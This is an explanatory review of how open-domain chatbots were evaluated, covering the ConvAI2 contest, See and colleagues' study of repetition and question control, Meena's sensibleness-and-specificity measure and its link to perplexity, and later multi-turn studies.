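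Hits@1 agrees with the crowd on every pair that doesn't include Lost in Conversation, apart from the tie between Little Baby and the baseline. F1 does much worse: among the baseline and the five finalists with an F1 score, it puts 8 of 15 pairs in the crowd's order, about what chance would give. ADAPT Centre had the second-highest F1 of all 23 teams and the lowest crowd rating of the six finalists.

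How often workers identified a model's persona did not predict how much they enjoyed the conversation either. They identified the persona of Hugging Face's model slightly more often than a human partner's, and that of ADAPT Centre's model 93 per cent of the time. Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to guess and the conversation dull.

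### Too many questions

Dinan and colleagues at first could not see why workers preferred Lost in Conversation. They checked reply length, use of rare words and repetition, but none of these clearly explained the preference. Workers wrote an average of 11.9 words per message to both chatbots. Hugging Face's chatbot repeated itself less than the winner did, and 97 per cent of its replies were unique, compared with 86 per cent of the winner's.

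They then drew a random sample of the two chatbots' conversations, and two annotators rated these conversations again without knowing which chatbot was which. The table gives the sample's average scores on the same 1-to-4 scale.

| Rater | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 2.8 | 3.29 |
| First blind annotator | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second blind annotator | 2 | 2.71 |

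Both annotators were harsher than the workers, but they also put Lost in Conversation ahead. In written comments, they criticized both chatbots for being repetitive, inconsistent and sometimes boring. A common complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot alone was that it "asked too many questions."

In all 100 conversations, the organisers counted the replies that began with "who", "what", "when", "where", "why" or "how". Hugging Face's chatbot gave 107 such replies and humans gave 12. At roughly five messages per conversation, about one in five of the chatbot's messages opened this way. In one published conversation, which the worker rated 2, it asked "what is your favorite rock? mine is rock." and later "do you have any pets? do you have pets?"

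None of the three metrics could have detected this. Perplexity and hits@1 test a model on conversations between two people, so the earlier messages are never the model's own. F1 uses the model's words but scores each reply separately. When two strangers are getting acquainted, a question is a reasonable next message at almost any point, and the fault appears only when the model asks too many.

Perplexity also doesn't measure decoding, which is how a chatbot picks its words, so two chatbots with the same model have the same perplexity even if one asks a question in every reply. Hugging Face's chatbot used a form of beam search, which builds several partial replies in parallel and keeps the most promising ones. It then chose among the finished replies partly by how well each fitted as the next message. That may have favoured safe, all-purpose questions, though nobody tested this in the contest.

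Two later comparisons fit the idea that Hugging Face's weakness lay in whole conversations. Liu, Chen and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 single replies from each chatbot, and the two scored nearly the same, with 2.017 for Lost in Conversation and 1.956 for Hugging Face. Their scale also ran from 1 to 4, but it had different criteria. A 2 meant that a reply suited its context, a 3 that it was also interesting, and a 4 that it was consistent with the persona. Part of the difference from the contest may therefore come from what the workers were asked to rate, rather than from the use of single replies instead of whole conversations.

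*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) compared whole conversations instead. Workers saw two conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. With the contest's own conversations, Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face by 54 per cent to 46. The winner was the same, but the margin was much slimmer, and it would take about 600 comparisons to put a 54 per cent win rate two standard errors from an even split. When each chatbot talked to a copy of itself, Lost in Conversation won 81 per cent of the time, because Hugging Face's chatbot quickly broke down with no person to steer it. Hugging Face's model had the best perplexity in the contest but was the worst of the seven tested at keeping up a conversation with itself.

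This explanation is plausible but unproven. Dinan and colleagues looked for it after they knew the result, and they call their conclusion tentative. The two chatbots also differed in their training data and in other ways that could have affected the ratings. The following year, researchers tested the effect of questions separately by changing only how often a single chatbot asked them.

Other faults besides questions build up over a conversation. Several finalists contradicted themselves within a few messages. One said it was a snowboard instructor and then that it worked for a food company. Another asked what its partner did for a living after the partner had mentioned working on computers, and the partner replied, "I just told you silly".

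### A nonsense sentence with the best F1

During the first round, the organisers discovered that a program could beat every entrant on F1 by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a sentence they had made by stringing together several frequent words from the training data. It scored 19.6 on the hidden test set, against 19.5 for Hugging Face.

The trick works because F1 ignores word order and gives a common word as much credit as a rare one. Suppose someone asks "What do you do?" and the reference reply is "I am a nurse and I like to hike." Without the article "a", the reference reply has eight words, and the nonsense sentence contains five of them: "i", "am", "and", "like" and "to". Its precision is 5/9, its recall is 5/8 and its F1 is 0.59. The answer "I teach maths at a school" shares only the word "I" with the reference reply, so its F1 is 0.15.

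Teams that tuned their models for F1 were therefore partly rewarding them for using common words. The organisers concluded that researchers should reconsider using F1 for chatbots. The real entrants also scored in a narrow range below the nonsense sentence. Fourteen of the 17 teams with an F1 score got between 14 and 20, so small differences between them meant little.

### Why the organisers threw out the volunteers' ratings

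In a third evaluation, which the organisers called "wild", volunteers could chat with the competing chatbots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram and rate them afterwards. This was closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. The organisers had planned to award the grand prize on a weighted average of the volunteers' and the paid workers' scores.

Dinan and colleagues expected the volunteers to follow the instructions less closely because they were unpaid, but the results were too poor to use. Many conversations were senseless, offensive or unrelated to the task. One volunteer sent seven messages, six of which were "Bye" and one "Yo", and then rated the chatbot 5 out of 5. Another had a friendly, coherent conversation about dogs and gave a 4. They could not systematically separate the good conversations from the bad, so they discounted all the volunteers' ratings and decided the contest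 on the paid workers' ratings alone.

The spam conversation shows how little a rating reveals about the person who gave it. The volunteer may have clicked at random or may have enjoyed pestering a chatbot. Either way, the 5 would have raised an average more than the 4. Anyone reading the transcript would see the problem at once, but reading thousands of transcripts is slow and requires deciding what counts as a bad conversation.

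The paid workers at least had to answer one question with a right answer. They identified the persona of a human partner 96 per cent of the time, where random clicking would give 50, so most of them must have read their partner's messages. This check was a by-product of the design, and it does not show that they thought carefully about the enjoyment score. It is also hard to apply to individuals because, as in Persona-Chat, a wrong guess can be the partner's fault.

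Discarding the volunteers' data also left the organisers without their only evidence of how the chatbots fared with people who had chosen to talk to them and whose conversations did not stop after six turns. A chatbot that repeats the same few replies can do well in a short paid conversation. Dinan and colleagues noted that Lost in Conversation's less varied replies might have tired users over longer use.

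### Whether the screening removed the best chatbot

Sixteen teams were screened out by automatic metrics before the human evaluation. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They argue that if metrics are a poor substitute for human judgement, screening by metric may remove the chatbot that people would have liked best. They make the same complaint about the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge, another contest of the period.

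Lost in Conversation, the eventual winner, qualified only by placing third on F1, the least trustworthy of the three metrics. It was eighth on hits@1. If a team had entered the nonsense sentence as its chatbot, that entry would have come first on F1 and pushed Lost in Conversation down to fourth. Under the rule as the organisers applied it, Lost in Conversation would then have been eliminated in the first round.

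The baseline is more direct evidence that screening on the metrics may well have excluded chatbots people would have enjoyed. It was not a contestant, but the organisers scored it on the metrics and had workers rate it in the same way as the finalists. It would not have qualified as an entry, because it was fourth on hits@1 and near the bottom on F1. Workers nevertheless rated it level with Little Baby, which came third, and well above Happy Minions and ADAPT Centre, which had both qualified. Nobody rated the rejected chatbots or High Five, which had the second-highest hits@1 and withdrew, so it is unknown whether any of them was better than Lost in Conversation.

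The organisers had to reduce the field somehow, and they wrote that this would have been very difficult without automatic metrics. Rating the other 16 teams would have taken 1,600 more conversations. They also argued that metrics can distinguish very poor models from competent ones, since an untrained model scores badly on all three, but have trouble with finer differences between similar models. Taking the top three on each metric may have been more forgiving than using a single combined score, and it allowed the eventual winner to get through.

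The organisers could instead have given every team a short round of human ratings. Twenty conversations for each of the 23 teams would have made 460, fewer than the 600 that the six finalists had. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, an average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.22. That is precise enough to tell a 3.1 from a 1.6, but not a 3.1 from a 2.7, so the leaders would still have needed a longer second round. Bad luck could also have eliminated a good chatbot, but its chances would not have depended on how many common words it used.

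## One chatbot in 28 versions (2019): how decoding and control change the ratings

Dinan and colleagues could only tentatively blame excessive questions for Hugging Face's defeat in ConvAI2, because its chatbot differed from the winner's in many other ways. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the habits of a single chatbot. They changed how much it repeated itself, how specific its wording was, how closely its replies related to its partner's last message and how often it asked questions. Crowd workers then chatted with 28 versions of it.

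The chatbot was a small generative model of an older design than GPT. The researchers trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, and then on Persona-Chat. They estimated that its perplexity of 26.83 and F1 of 17.02 would have placed it fourth in the first round of ConvAI2. With ordinary beam search, though, it conversed poorly. Nearly half of the word pairs in its replies had already appeared in its earlier replies in the same conversation, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

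### Two ways to change a habit

The first control method, weighted decoding, leaves the model as it is and changes how the program picks words. For each word that could come next, the program adds a bonus or penalty to the logarithm of the model's probability:

score(word) = ln P(word) + Σ weight × feature(word).

A feature is a number that a program can calculate for any word. The repetition feature is 1 if the word would complete a pair of words that the chatbot has used in an earlier message, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chatbot has already asked "do you have any pets?" and its new reply begins with "do". The model gives "you" a probability of 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51. Adding the researchers' usual weight of −3.5 lowers the score to −4.01, so "you" now ranks behind any unpenalised word with a probability above about 0.018. A weight of minus infinity bans repeated pairs altogether.

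Specificity works the same way, with a feature that is higher for rarer words. When a partner said they were studying law, the unmodified chatbot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it added, "How long have you been studying?" With a weight of 7, it wrote, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Relatedness uses a feature that measures how close a word is in meaning to the partner's last message. When the weight was too high, the chatbot listed related words, as in a reply about coffee that ended "espresso, latte, tea, etc."

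The second method, conditional training, teaches the model the behaviour during training. A program first labels the replies in the training data, for instance by checking each one for a question mark. The researchers then group the replies under settings from 0 to 10, so that about 30 per cent of those under setting 3 contain a question, about 40 per cent under setting 4, and so on. The model receives the setting as an extra input during training and learns how often to ask questions at each one. The researchers then choose one setting for a whole conversation, without specifying which replies should contain a question.

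Neither method worked for all four habits. Conditional training failed for repetition because the data had too few examples of people repeating themselves for the model to learn from. Weighted decoding handled questions badly, since a bonus for question words could produce "What???????" and a penalty on them discouraged harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to knit". See and colleagues therefore used weighted decoding for repetition and relatedness, conditional training for questions, and both for specificity. The versions that changed relatedness, specificity or questions also had repetition control.

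### What the workers thought

More than 100 workers rated each version. Each worker chatted for six turns, then answered eight questions about engagingness, interestingness, inquisitiveness, listening, repetition, fluency, making sense and humanness. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 4. The engagingness question came from ConvAI2. For humanness, workers said whether their partner was definitely a bot (1), probably a bot (2), probably a human (3) or definitely a human (4).

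The table gives average scores for some of the versions. The two percentage columns come from replies to a set of Persona-Chat conversations, and the human percentages are for the people in those conversations.

| Partner | Word pairs repeated | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.7% | 28.8% | 3.31 | 3.23 | 3.84 | 3.40 |
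| Most probable word each time | 35.9% | 6.5% | 2.31 | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.78 |
| Beam search | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.35 | 2.35 | 3.40 | 1.81 |
| Beam search, repetition control | 0.7% | 50.0% | 2.89 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 2.50 |
| The same, more questions | 0.8% | 65.7% | 3.07 | 2.97 | 3.53 | 2.42 |
| The same, more specific (weight 4) | 0.1% | 45.5% | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 2.49 |
| The same, far too specific (weight 8) | 0.0% | 26.7% | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 1.86 |

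Repetition control alone raised engagingness from 2.35 to 2.89, a gain of about four standard errors, and improved the other seven ratings too. See and colleagues conclude that it brought the chatbot close to human scores on everything except humanness. That is fair for the scores they corrected for harsh and generous raters, where the chatbot got 2.82 for engagingness and a human partner got 3.04. The gap is wider in the uncorrected scores, at 2.89 against 3.31. Repetition control closed about 70 per cent of the original gap in the corrected scores and a little over half in the uncorrected ones.

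Humanness stayed well below the human level by either measure. On average, workers were undecided whether the improved chatbot was a bot or a person, but they enjoyed talking to it almost as much as some enjoyed talking to people. A single question about overall quality would have hidden this difference between humanness and enjoyment.

Relatedness control did not help at any setting. Before the study, the researchers had read 100 examples and judged that a moderate setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner. Workers rated that setting slightly lower for listening (3.27, against 3.37 with no relatedness control) and clearly lower for making sense (3.49 against 3.73). See and colleagues suspect that the workers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and bland, unrelated replies less.

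### Seventeen versions with one perplexity

Eleven of the 28 versions used conditional training, which changes the model and can therefore change its perplexity. The other 17 all used the original model and differed only in decoding, which does not affect perplexity. See and colleagues report perplexity only for the original model, but that figure, 26.83, applies to all 17 versions. Their engagingness ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.01.

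Perplexity would be more misleading if it measured the probabilities after the penalties are applied. The strictest repetition control gives zero probability to any word that completes a repeated pair of words. People do repeat some pairs, so this version would give zero probability to words that people really wrote, and its perplexity would be infinite. Yet workers gave it 2.96 for engagingness, well above the 2.35 for plain beam search.

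Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, found a similarly large effect from reply length. They stopped a much bigger chatbot from ending a reply before 20 tokens, which raised its average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3. Raters who compared its conversations with conversations between two people chose the chatbot as more engaging 49 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent without the minimum length. The model and its perplexity were the same in both cases.

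### Why word-by-word scores miss faults that build up

The decoding method can greatly change how often the same model asks questions. In See and colleagues' study, 6 per cent of replies contained a question when the program always took the most probable next word, and 81 per cent did with beam search, compared with 29 per cent of human replies. Suppose that at some point in a chat 29 per cent of people would ask a question, usually one of a few stock ones, while the other 71 per cent would make one of thousands of different statements. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will have an excellent perplexity. But a stock question may still be the single most probable reply, and then a program that searches for the most probable reply will ask one nearly every time.

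Perplexity doesn't capture a chatbot's repetition because the earlier messages in the test come from people. A chatbot might ask about pets in its second message and again in its fourth, but its first question never appears in the test conversation. The test measures only how well the chatbot predicts what a person said next, and that person usually isn't repeating anything.

A model's tendency to contradict earlier statements can raise its perplexity only slightly. Suppose a speaker has mentioned having two dogs, and a later reply of ten tokens contains "I have a". After "I have", the model gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and "no", as in "I have no pets", a probability of 0.2. If it had ruled out "no" and shared that 0.2 among the other words in proportion, "a" would have had 0.5. The mistake multiplies perplexity on the reply by (0.5/0.4)^(1/10), an increase of about 2 per cent. If the chatbot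 samples words from these probabilities, it will contradict itself at that point in one conversation in five, and its partner is likely to notice.

This mistake does not lower token accuracy, because "a" is still the most probable word. Token accuracy otherwise misses the same problems that perplexity misses, so a chatbot can have a high token accuracy and still ask the same question in every reply.

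Measuring repetition requires text that the chatbot wrote. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports perplexity and next-token accuracy, and separately measures the share of repeated word sequences in generated text. Such a count can find copied wording but would miss rephrased repetition, as when a chatbot says it likes horror and then that it loves scary movies, an example Dinan and colleagues found in ConvAI2.

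### How many questions are too many

See and colleagues tested six question settings, all with repetition control.

| Replies with a question | 2% | 17% | 49% | 66% | 80% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| Listening | 3.29 | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.12 | 3.18 |

They conclude that a rate of about 66 per cent is most engaging, more than double the 29 per cent in human conversations. This version scored 3.07, close to the 3.11 of Lost in Conversation, which had trained on about 12 times as much text.

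The evidence for an optimum at 66 per cent is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.09, so if all six versions were equally enjoyable, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.23 between the highest and the lowest, the same as the gap in the table. It is safer to conclude that the rate of questions made little difference to workers' enjoyment over a very wide range. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, only 11.9 per cent of workers said the chatbot asked about them too much.

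This seems to conflict with the ConvAI2 diagnosis of too many questions. In the 2019 study, plain beam search put a question in 81 per cent of replies and scored 2.35 for engagingness, while a version with an 80 per cent rate and repetition control scored 2.90. The second version had also gone through conditional training, so repetition was not the only difference, but the number of questions cannot explain the gap. Hugging Face's chatbot may have annoyed people because its questions were repeated or irrelevant, not because it asked too many. The question counts are not quite comparable, since the ConvAI2 count covers only replies that began with a question word.

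Strangers in the Persona-Chat task are also instructed to get to know each other, which makes questions welcome. See and colleagues caution that people may be less patient with constant questions in ordinary conversation.

### The same chatbots side by side

The more specific versions used rarer words, which the researchers expected to make them more interesting, but their interestingness ratings barely changed on the 1-to-4 scale. Repetition control alone scored 2.96, compared with 3.00 and 3.06 for specificity weights of 4 and 6, and 2.90 for a version with conditional training. None of these differences is as large as one standard error.

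See and colleagues then ran an A/B test on whole conversations from the main study. Workers saw two side by side, chose the more interesting speaker and typed a short reason. The chatbot with a weight of 6 won 84.1 per cent of choices against the version with repetition control alone, compared with 75.5 per cent for the one with a weight of 4 and 56.2 per cent for the one with conditional training. All three results were statistically significant. The most common reason was that the winner gave more information.

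The researchers offer two explanations. First, interestingness is subjective, so one worker's 3 may be another's 2. Second, the rating question asked how interesting the conversation was, while the A/B question asked about the speaker. Workers giving ratings may have been rating the task of swapping small talk with a stranger, which limits how interesting any partner can be. The A/B workers also read both conversations without having taken part in either, so the format was only one of several differences.

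Another difference was that See and colleagues screened the A/B workers. Besides 500 choices for each comparison, they collected 200 choices between a human speaker and the chatbot with repetition control. An attentive reader should usually find the human more interesting, so these pairs work as an attention check. After they removed workers they judged to be low quality, about 300 choices per comparison remained. Cohen's kappa among the remaining workers averaged 0.6, which is moderately good agreement for a matter of taste.

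The expected answer in this check is less certain than a factual one. In the main study, people had scored only 0.27 higher than this chatbot for interestingness, less than a third of a standard deviation, so a careful worker could sincerely prefer the chatbot in a given pair. People also use rarer words than the chatbot does, so the screening may have favoured workers who like detailed replies, which is the quality under test.

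By a rough calculation, if the 200 or so discarded choices in each comparison had split evenly, the win rates over all 500 would have been about 70 per cent for the weight of 6, 65 per cent for the weight of 4 and 54 per cent for conditional training. The first two would still be clear wins, but the third would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

### Repetition and long conversations in newer models

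Present-day chatbots rarely repeat whole phrases as the 2019 model did, but some repeat themselves in subtler ways. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) labelled what each message in emotional-support conversations did, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. Chatbots repeated a move in their next message 50 to 56 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for human supporters. Part of the gap arises because the chatbots gave advice in most of their messages, so advice would often appear in consecutive messages anyway. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was almost the same for chatbots and people, so it did not detect the pattern. Users were somewhat less willing to return to chatbots that repeated moves more often (a correlation of −0.29).

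Those conversations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found that some users still complained about stock phrases and repeated explanations, while others reported clearer writing. They also found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Speech models have a cruder version of the problem. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), seven of nine additional models eventually began to repeat themselves on long inputs, though the researchers tried only one input with each.

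*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can keep track of a task over several messages. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Scores for 15 models were on average 39 per cent lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability.

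Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then replayed the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by 0.027. The replacement helped considerably when the model had to call software functions but hurt when it had to write code.

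Fluent replies can also hide a failure to remember. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A list that includes lilies reads well, but lilies are poisonous to cats. A rater who saw only the final request and the reply would have no reason to mark the list down. The best of 22 model configurations, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1 per cent of its replies. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so models will fail less often in everyday use.

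## Meena (2020): the evidence that perplexity does track human ratings

Perplexity doesn't measure how a chatbot picks its words, which is why See and colleagues found such different ratings for 17 versions with the same perplexity. It may still be a good guide to the quality of the underlying model. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) give the best evidence for this in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They trained different versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, and found that people's ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

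Google trained Meena, a generative model, on 867 million replies from public social media conversations, about 40 billion words. Each reply came with up to seven of the messages before it. Meena's only training goal was to predict the next token, which amounts to lowering its perplexity. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a perplexity of 10.2 on the test conversations.

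### Two yes-or-no questions

Crowd workers first judged whether a reply made sense in the conversation. They had to answer no if it seemed off in any way, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. A reply also failed if it contradicted an earlier one, for example if a chatbot said it didn't like films after saying it mostly liked science fiction films.

If the reply made sense, the worker then said whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply that made no sense automatically counted as not specific. An answer to "I love tennis" that mentions Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other remarks.

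Sensibleness is the percentage of replies that made sense, and specificity is the percentage that were specific. The researchers combined them into the sensibleness and specificity average:

SSA = (sensibleness + specificity) / 2.

To show why they needed both questions, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that could hold something like a conversation. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0)/2, or 35 per cent. DialoGPT was specific 39 per cent of the time, so its SSA is 51 per cent, which more believably ranks it above GenericBot.

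In live conversations between two people, 97 per cent of messages made sense and 75 per cent were specific, for an SSA of 86 per cent. A chatbot could score higher than this human average. For example, one that made sense 90 per cent of the time and was always specific when it did would score 90 per cent.

The researchers also asked workers whether replies looked like something a human might write. Across several chatbots and a set of human replies, SSA explained 96 per cent of the variance in these judgements. Sensibleness alone explained 99 per cent and specificity alone 89 per cent, so including specificity made the score a slightly worse match for perceived humanness. The researchers still preferred SSA, partly because it penalises dull and vague replies.

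### Fixed contexts and live chats

For the static evaluation, the researchers assembled 1,477 short contexts. They started with 315 single remarks, some from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people, and extended them into 500 two-message contexts and 662 three-message contexts. Each version of Meena replied to every context, and five crowd workers labelled each reply.

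For the interactive evaluation, workers chatted with the chatbot about anything they liked and labelled each of its replies. Each conversation had 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides. The researchers collected 100 conversations, with at least 700 labelled replies, for each version. They told workers in advance that their partner was an experimental chatbot, whereas workers in the Persona-Chat study did not know.

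Workers agreed only modestly in the static evaluation. Raw agreement was 76 per cent for sensibleness (Krippendorff's alpha 0.42) and 66 per cent for specificity (alpha 0.30). Both alphas are well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The researchers call the agreement reasonable for subjective questions and point out that they only use totals over many replies.

The best version's SSA varied little when the researchers repeated each kind of evaluation seven times with newly generated replies. The standard deviation was 2 percentage points in the static evaluation and 1 point in the live one. Averaging over hundreds of replies cancels most of the workers' disagreement, but it cannot correct a misunderstanding that most of them share, such as too loose an idea of what "specific" means.

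For the human score of 86 per cent, five workers who had not taken part in the conversation labelled each message, and the majority decided. For the chatbot, the person chatting with it labelled its messages. A majority vote pushes scores away from 50 per cent. If each worker independently has a 70 per cent chance of calling a message specific, a majority of five will do so about 84 per cent of the time. The real gap between Meena and people may therefore be smaller than the gap between their scores.

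### The correlation

Adiwardana and colleagues varied the model's number of layers, length of training and some design details, but kept the training data and decoding method the same. In live chats, perplexity explained 93 per cent of the variance in SSA, a correlation of about −0.96. In the static evaluation, it explained 94 per cent of the variance in SSA, 93 per cent in sensibleness and 94 per cent in specificity.

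This result is remarkable because none of the nine metrics in Liu, Lowe and colleagues' 2016 study had a correlation above 0.36 with people's ratings. But the 2016 study tested how well metrics ranked single replies, whereas Google compared whole versions of a chatbot using averages over hundreds of replies, which are much easier to predict.

The relationship was just as strong in the live chats, where workers chose their own subjects, as with the fixed contexts. This makes it less likely that the fixed contexts merely happened to suit models with low perplexity.

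This finding is useful to developers because perplexity needs no crowd workers and training already improves it. A team can calculate perplexity for every version it trains and pay for ratings only for the most promising ones.

The best version of Meena outscored several established chatbots. Three of them, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and the Chinese-language XiaoIce, relied on hand-built components. The table gives the results from live chats. The paper does not give numbers for Meena's separate scores on the two questions.

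| Partner | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena with tuned decoding and filters | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, best trained version | – | – | 72% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

The chatbots were not tested under equal conditions. Google employees chatted with Mitsuku and XiaoIce through their public apps, and XiaoIce's developers said that the public version was limited. Google also had to write its own decoding program for DialoGPT because Microsoft had not released one.

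XiaoIce had a lower SSA in live chats than GenericBot had on the fixed contexts. But XiaoIce's developers designed it to keep people talking over the long term, and the volunteers reported that its replies showed empathy and personality. A low SSA therefore does not mean that people would dislike a chatbot.

### How far the line reaches

The correlation comes from a single family of models trained on the same conversations with the same vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. This makes their perplexities comparable, which is often not the case for chatbots from different teams. The correlation is not evidence about chatbots with other training data, or about those like Mitsuku that assign no probabilities to words.

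The 93 per cent also depends on how much the versions differed in perplexity. If the total variance in SSA is 100 units, 93 follow perplexity and 7 do not. Among versions whose perplexities are spread a quarter as widely, the part that follows perplexity shrinks to 93/16, or about 5.8, because variance goes with the square of the spread. The other 7 remain. Perplexity then explains 5.8 of 12.8 units, or 45 per cent of the variance, even though the versions lie along the same line with the same scatter around it. A developer choosing between two good candidates is also comparing versions within a narrow range of perplexities.

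Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that lowering perplexity further may bring SSA to the human level of 86 per cent, but they write that they do not know if the trend holds at lower perplexities. The best version scored 72 per cent, so reaching 86 would mean extrapolating the trend 14 points beyond the data.

A comparison from the same year suggests that this relationship may flatten. The researchers who made their chatbot more engaging by lengthening its replies also built a version with 9.4 billion parameters instead of 2.7 billion. The larger version had slightly lower perplexity, averaging 8.59 against 8.98 over four sets of conversations. Raters who compared the two directly found the smaller one more engaging 56 per cent of the time. That margin may be due to chance, but the lower perplexity brought no visible benefit.

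This helps to reconcile Meena with ConvAI2. Smith and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that perplexity does not always match human judgement, although its winner had no perplexity score. Of the four finalists with scores, Hugging Face had by far the best perplexity and the highest rating. The other three had similar perplexities, and their ratings followed no clear order. The finalists also differed in model, training data and decoding, which Google either held constant or varied only within one design.

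Both studies fit the view that perplexity separates weak versions of a design from strong ones and can identify a chatbot that is far ahead of its rivals, but is a poor way to rank different designs of similar strength. The ConvAI2 results support this view, but the competition had too few entries to prove it.

### Seven points from the same model

Google raised Meena's SSA by changing how the program chose its replies, which perplexity does not measure. For each reply, Meena drew 20 candidates at random, favouring probable words, and sent the most probable one. Drawing 20 candidates instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points. Choosing only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step raised SSA from 72 to 74 per cent.

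The largest of the later gains came from a rule against repetition. In about a third of the live chats, the chatbot began to repeat itself towards the end. In one published example it said five times that it would love to go to Japan, even after its partner accused it of lying. The researchers had the program discard any candidate reply that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier message, which raised SSA from 74 to 79 per cent. The final version also had a filter for offensive replies.

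These changes closed half of the 14-point gap to the human score, though the trained model and its perplexity of 10.2 stayed the same. The strong correlation therefore depends on every version using the same decoding method.

### Sensible and specific, but no help

Neither question covers whether a reply helped anyone. In a published conversation, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*. When its partner asked who the main characters were, it answered "Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck", who appear in neither film. Workers are supposed to mark false replies as not sensible, but a worker who has not seen the films may well accept this one, and it is specific.

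The fixed contexts rarely test knowledge. Adiwardana and colleagues note that they consist mostly of social conversation and leave out simple arithmetic and factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs. In pilot studies, they found that asking workers extra questions added no information and that more subjective questions lowered agreement. Both findings are plausible for the chatbots of 2020, which often failed even to make sense.

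In *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's next chatbot after Meena, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) write that rating sensibleness and specificity is not sufficient once models improve. Their example is a chatbot that explains how to throw a ball by saying that you pick it up and then throw it. The answer makes sense and is specific to the question, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to throw a ball.

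Thoppilan and colleagues added a question about whether a reply was interesting, and separately measured safety, groundedness and helpfulness. Safety concerns harmful or biased replies. Groundedness is the share of replies supported by authoritative sources, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Helpfulness applied to chatbots with a particular role, and a reply counted as helpful only if the user had checked that its information was correct and found it useful.

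"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" (2022) compared models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. Size alone improved the average of the sensible, specific and interesting scores, much as it had for Meena, but safety and groundedness remained far below human levels. To improve those, the researchers had to train the model further on examples that workers had labelled. The paper does not present this as a test of perplexity, but larger models usually predict text better, so the result suggests that better prediction improves some qualities much more than others.

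### Tests since Meena

Later studies have mostly compared perplexity with measures other than ratings of chat. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared the perplexity of many variants of the Transformer, the type of model on which Meena is built, with their scores on three tests after further training. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tasks, 0.80 for summarising news articles and 0.69 for answering factual questions, the task that depends most on knowledge. The paper calls the relationship "surprisingly weak" given Google's result, though it is still fairly strong.

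After next-token prediction, chatbot developers now usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences, which can break the link between perplexity and answer quality. *LIMA* (2023) trained a model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers got worse while the quality of its answers improved, and the pattern was similar for models of three sizes. ChatGPT, not people, graded the answers for helpfulness, but the researchers had also noticed the pattern themselves and ended up choosing the best version by hand.

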